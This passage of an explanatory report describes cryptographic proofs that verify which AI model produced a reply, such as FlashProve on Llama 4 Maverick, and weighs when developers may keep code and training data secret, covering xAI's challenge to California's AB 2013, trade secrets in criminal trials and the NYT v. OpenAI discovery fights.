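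The provider commits to the encoded record first, and a hash of that commitment determines which entries it must reveal, so it can't choose convenient ones. Random numbers mixed into the record keep the revealed entries from exposing the weights. Cryptographers call a short proof of this general kind a zkSNARK.

### From small models to 400 billion weights

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) showed how a developer could prove a model's test results without releasing the weights, and how users could later check that the model they were using had the same weights. The largest language models it demonstrated were small transformers. zkLLM, another system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights.

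Such proofs are now feasible for models with tens of billions of weights, though Bicakci called them "computationally prohibitive" at that size as late as April 2026. In August the start-up Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, though noze notes that outsiders cannot rerun the company's tests. In November Anthropic released FlashProve with its code and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion weights.

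| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One H100 chip, 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of memory |
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Computing cost | 72 to 94 times the chip time of simply running the model |

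The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. Part of the speedup comes from the model's design. FlashProve's work grows with the number of weights used per token, and the model uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token.

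The headline speed applies when the provider proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of about 17 tokens a second for a single request, so proving a request of the maximum length takes about a minute. That maximum is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so the biologist's 20-page proposal would be far too long.

Few providers would accept a 72-fold increase in cost for every reply, but they could prove only a sample. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so a customer could collect signed replies and later demand proofs for a random selection. If a provider had swapped in a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, the chance that 50 randomly chosen replies would all be genuine is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The statistical tests for swapped models were poor at detecting such mixtures, and the best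 of them needed the model's weights. To check 50 full-length proofs, the customer would need about 14 minutes and would have to download about 940 megabytes. If the provider proved one reply in every thousand, its computing costs would rise by 7% to 9%.

For the check to be fair, the proof has to use the same arithmetic as the server that generated the reply. Otherwise a rounding difference could change the reply, and an honest provider could not prove its own answer.

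Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the computation and opens a few random samples of it, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes for Llama-2-7B. These samples could well expose a completely different model, because it would alter the record throughout, but they would probably miss a small change. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports a check that is about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof on the same model, also with a weaker guarantee. That may be enough for a customer who only wants to know whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises.

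### Checking the software that checks the proof

Developers have their own reason to use such proofs. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the proofs could expose attackers who tamper with a model's replies and resellers who swap models. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that they could also help a company detect an insider who had interfered with its model.

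A mistake in the checking program could make it accept a false proof. Anthropic's team, which built FlashProve with Claude's help, therefore stated and proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, the language used for the Riemann proof. It also released two checking programs, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean. A Lean proof shows that the slow program accepts only claims covered by the security proof, and the two programs gave the same result on every test.

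Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. This is more worrying for the provider than for the customer, because a bug in that program could leak information about the weights, but a sound checker would still reject a false proof.

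### What the fingerprint stands for

A valid proof shows that a reply came from the weights with a certain fingerprint. If the weights are public, as Llama's are, anyone with suitable hardware can calculate the fingerprint and confirm that it belongs to the advertised model. With a closed model, customers have to trust the company about which model the fingerprint belongs to. The proofs would still be valid if the company had committed to a worse model than the one it advertised.

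The proof also covers only what the company included in it. If the company adds hidden instructions to a customer's question, the right weights can still produce a slanted reply. Bicakci's design therefore measures the prompt and the rubric together with the model. A company running a commercial chatbot would also have to measure everything else around the model, and those parts change much more often.

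A proof of this kind doesn't show whether the scoring method is any good. The nurse who moves with each hospital contract would receive a valid proof that her score is 612 even if the method is poor. A proof can still help her indirectly by showing that the model that scored her is the same one researchers tested on 10,000 borrowers.

Fingerprints could do the same for safety audits. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could have one version of a model tested and release another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about it. A commitment works better than an identifier the developer assigns, because the developer can't move it to different weights. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor published the fingerprint of the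 model it had examined, users could tell from their next proof whether the audit still applied to the model answering them.

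## When is it justified to keep code and training data secret?

Even with a valid proof of her score, the nurse can't find out whether the penalty for moving makes sense unless somebody examines the model and its training data. The lender may have good reasons to keep both secret. Owners usually say that disclosure would destroy commercial value, expose other people's data, help attackers or let people game their scores. But a reason that justifies not publishing something may not justify withholding it from a court's expert, and any of these reasons can weaken with time.

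### The incentive to invest

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by Elon Musk's AI company, presents a strong version of the commercial argument. Developers spend heavily on finding good training data, especially from sources their rivals have overlooked. For a legal model, most developers would think of the courts' own websites, but one that also collected lawyers' briefs might do better. Finding out which sources help is expensive, while copying a published list costs very little. If every developer had to publish its list, fewer would pay to search.

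This is a good argument against publishing the list, but a weaker one against showing it to someone who has promised not to use it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. xAI already shares such information with employees who sign confidentiality agreements, and it remains a trade secret.

The law also protects a trade secret for as long as the owner can keep it, whereas a patent expires after about 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention. Training data probably loses its commercial value much sooner. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and had replaced it three times by July 2025, so a list of Grok-1's sources would be far less useful to a rival today than a list for the newest model.

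### xAI's challenge to California's law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes developers of generative AI that Californians can use post a "high-level summary" of their training data, including for systems released since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include:

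- who owns the datasets or where they came from
- how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned them, and why
- when the developer collected and first used them.

Developers don't have to publish their code, their weights or the data itself. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but has no exception for trade secrets.

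xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day. It argued that the law was too vague, forced it to speak and took its property. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that this can cover trade secrets. According to xAI, the whole value of a secret lies in the right to keep others out, so forced publication takes it outright, much as if the state had seized a piece of land. Alternatively, xAI argued that the law interferes with its property so severely that it amounts to a taking. To decide that, a court weighs the economic damage, the public purpose of the law and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested.

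Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which the first argument has succeeded for a trade secret. He also doubts that a summary would reveal one, since a company can say that it filters its data without describing the filter, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries. He finds more merit in two other points. The law covers models released before it existed, so a developer can't escape its duty for those models by leaving California now. Disclosure to a regulator might also meet part of the public's need.

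On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI had mostly described the AI industry in general, and had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

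Bernal considered the free speech claim stronger. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people who are choosing a product. The state must therefore show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point but had not shown that it was likely to. He was also unconvinced that the law was too vague, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

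xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force in the meantime. xAI told the appeal judges that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals, and California replied that the company had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could also threaten laws that make developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks.

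The summaries posted so far reveal little. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator can't learn from it whether OpenAI used her drawings, nor can a researcher learn whether the training data included the questions in a test. This makes California's case difficult, because the more general a summary is, the less likely it is to reveal a secret and the less consumers learn from it. Some facts, though, are useful to consumers without revealing a secret. For example, users may well want to know whether a company trains on their conversations, and a rival gains almost nothing from the answer.

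### The European summary

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that copyright holders can enforce their rights without developers revealing trade secrets. The European Commission's template does this by requiring more detail about some kinds of data than others.

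| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | The sources or owners of the datasets | The domains that supplied the most content: the top 10%, or fewer for small companies |
| Amount of data | General ranges allowed | Broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed it | Whether the developer has licences, without naming the sellers |
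| Trade secrets | No exception, but the summary is only "high-level" | The template asks for less detail where secrecy matters more |

A newspaper whose website supplied a lot of text can look for its name in a European training-data summary, but an illustrator's site would probably be too small to be listed. The summary gives the amount of text as a range whose upper end is 10,000 times its lower end, so a rival learns very little from it. xAI also offers its models in Europe, and whatever it publishes there can no longer be a secret in California.

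### Secrets in a criminal trial

Developers have used the commercial argument to withhold code from defendants, even when its output may help send them to prison. Legal scholar Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) argues that trade secrets should not be privileged in criminal cases. A privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence. Wexler contends that the trade secret privilege has little basis in history, harms defendants and gives owners more protection than trade secret law does. That law mainly forbids stealing a secret or breaking a duty to keep it, and an expert who reads code under a protective order does neither.

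She also objects to using the same rule in both civil and criminal courts. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2018), she points out that the two have very different procedures for obtaining evidence, so the same rule produces different results in each.

*Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty* (Michaels, 2023) retells the case of a New York prisoner who was denied parole because of a flawed risk score. He found a mistake in the data behind the score but could not prove that it mattered, because the developer kept the weights secret. The loan applicant with the mistyped income would have the same problem. She can prove that she earns $5,000 more than her file says, but unless she knows that each $1,000 adds 2 points to her score, she can't show that the error caused the denial.

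Michaels compares criminal cases with patent suits, where the experts who see the code often work for a competitor. The competitor could profit from a leak, whereas a defendant in a criminal trial rarely has a software business. Courts still accept claims of secrecy more often in criminal cases.

Developers reply that disclosure can cost them revenue. Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have refused defendants access to forensic source code on trade secret grounds, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. Another objection is that the code could leak. Laboratories use the same program in thousands of cases, so hundreds of experts might eventually read the code, and one careless expert could leak it. But judges can set strict conditions on access. In a civil dispute described in IPWatchdog's *The Judicial Balancing Act* (2022), engineers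 accused of taking a former employer's secrets could look at a description of those secrets for only 15 minutes, without taking notes and with their lawyer present. Nobody could review 170,000 lines of code that way, but the New Jersey court in *Pickett* found workable terms in patent cases.

Natalie Ram argues that forensic software does not need trade secrecy for an efficient level of innovation, according to a summary of her work in Written Description (2017). Her argument counters another possible objection to disclosure, that companies would stop making the software if they had to show it to defendants. New York City's medical examiner, a public office, developed its own DNA program, so private profit is not the only motive for making one.

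Some developers say that the code is poor evidence and that tests on known samples are better. If that is true in a particular case, the judge can refuse the request for the code as irrelevant, without relying on a trade secret privilege. Samuelson (2017), in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, adds that judges created the privilege in most states, so judges could also correct it.

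### Other people's data

Training data and user records contain information about people who have no part in a dispute. Those people did not agree to let a newspaper's lawyers read their medical questions, and a published record can embarrass them for the rest of their lives. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to keep raw records from the public, possibly for decades, but a poor reason to withhold a list of sources or program code, which normally contains no personal records.

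*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In autumn 2024 OpenAI gave lawyers for the *Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which to search the training data. Austin (2024) reports that the lawyers and their experts spent more than 150 hours searching that November. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines.

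OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the file names and folder structure. According to Notebookcheck, the publishers said that without these they could not use the data to work out where their articles had been used. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) puts the loss at a week's worth of results. OpenAI disputed the publishers' account, and its lawyers later blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. The publishers did not suggest that the loss was deliberate. Whoever was at fault, inspectors who work on the owner's computers need a backup of their notes that the owner can't alter.

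The two sides then fought over users' conversations with ChatGPT, which might contain copied articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI formally objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). The judge was concerned that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete the evidence (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

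The court eventually reached a compromise. OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025, and in January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. That sample is large enough for most purposes. If one conversation in 10,000 reproduced part of an article, the sample would contain about 2,000 examples.

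In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs. They also accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their articles (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If this is true, the publishers were searching in 2024 without knowing they could ask for those tools. In a different copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge said the number "seems rather fanciful to me" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). Outsiders can't rely on an owner's list of training material unless someone can compare it with the data.

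Records kept secret during a lawsuit can later become public. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes records that became public in September. In one, the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copying was lawful.

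Secrecy can also harm the privacy it is supposed to protect. In a brief supporting California's law, a group of AI researchers warned that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). People can't object to a company's use of their data if they don't know the company has it.

### Help for attackers

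Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer can't take the file back. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing its weights might lead to deaths. That risk is a very strong reason to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models from the public, but it doesn't justify hiding the point table a lender uses to score applicants.

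Training data is a harder case. The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that leaving certain material out of training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for weapons, and that the public can't tell whether a developer has done so. But a detailed list of the excluded papers would show terrorists which papers to look for. A trusted inspector could compare the list with the training data and publish only the result.

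The argument for secrecy is much weaker for ordinary program code than for dangerous model weights. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. If code is safe only while nobody reads it, its owner should fix it. Security researchers who find a flaw often give the owner about 90 days before they publish, which seems a reasonable limit for this kind of secrecy. Dangerous weights have no such time limit, because the reason for withholding them weakens only when equally capable models are freely available or good defences exist.

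The same reason can also cover information that would speed up rival developers, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment.

### Gaming the score

Suppose the invented lender publishes its point table. An applicant who has moved four times could use her parents' address and gain 20 points without becoming any more likely to repay. If enough people did this, recorded moves would no longer predict repayment. The lender would have more defaults and might charge honest borrowers more.

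Publishing other parts of the table would do no harm. An applicant who learns that missed payments count against her can improve her score by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. She can't easily invent a higher income if the lender checks with her employer. Secrecy therefore helps only with facts that people can easily change or fake and that the lender can't verify. FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit scores, tells the public that payment history makes up about 35% of a score and amounts owed about 30%, and lenders still use the scores.

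The argument doesn't apply to an auditor, who isn't applying for a loan, or to a suspect, who can't change his DNA after reading STRmix's code. The argument is also weaker once the lender has replaced its model. The lender could then publish the old table so that people it had refused could check their scores, though it might fairly withhold any part that the new model still uses.

### Openness without accountability

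*Seeing without knowing* (Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. An organisation can release so much material that nobody finds the important part. Readers may see a system's components without understanding how it behaves, and the system may change after they have looked. Disclosure can also leave the checking to individuals who have neither the time nor the training. Most seriously, people who discover a fault may have no power to make anyone correct it. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying how the code, data, staff and institution work together, instead of only the code.

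A company could easily use their argument to defend secrecy, though that is not what the argument does. If the lender published its table, the nurse would learn that she had lost 20 points because of her moves, but the lender could still ignore her unless a regulator or court could intervene. AB 2013 has a similar weakness, because it contains no penalties of its own and officials must use another law to enforce it.

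It is hard to know in advance who will make good use of a document. Few Spanish pensioners could have done much with BOSCO's design documents, but Civio found the program's faults in them. A regulator can order a correction, but it might never have examined the documents.

### Who should have to prove harm?

The owner of a secret often suffers only a small part of the harm from an error the secret hides. Suppose a fault in the lender's program rejects 500 applicants a year who would have repaid their loans. Each of them pays $2,000 more for a loan elsewhere, or $1 million in total, while the lender loses $300 of profit on each, or $150,000. If secrecy is worth $400,000 a year to the lender, it will keep the code closed. If disclosure would have exposed the fault, the lender and the applicants together would have been $750,000 a year better off with open code. The imbalance in harm may be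 far greater in a criminal trial, where the defendant can lose years of his life while the software company loses nothing.

The owner, unlike the challenger, also knows what the secret contains and what harm a leak would do, so it makes sense for the owner to prove that harm. American civil courts already require a party that wants to protect documents to show specific harm for each one, and naming a general category is not enough, as Plaintiff Magazine's *Fighting protective and secrecy orders* explains. Spain's Supreme Court required something similar of the ministry that ran BOSCO, and the EU's top court lets an authority or a judge weigh a trade secret against a person's right to an explanation.

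If an owner can't prove that disclosure would cause harm without revealing the secret, it can reveal the secret to the judge alone. xAI, for example, could have asked to describe its datasets in a sealed filing. Harm is harder to prove for dangerous weights, because nobody can show in advance that a particular terrorist will download them. The owner should be allowed to keep such weights from the public if it gives a credible account of how the harm could happen and accepts inspection by someone it did not choose.

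The challenger should have to show something too, or companies would face requests from anyone hoping to find a fault by luck. The defence in *Pickett* had to explain what it needed and why. Once a challenger has done that, the owner should have to show what harm would result from letting that person see the material under a protective order. Evidence that publication would help the owner's rivals is not enough, because the order would forbid publication.
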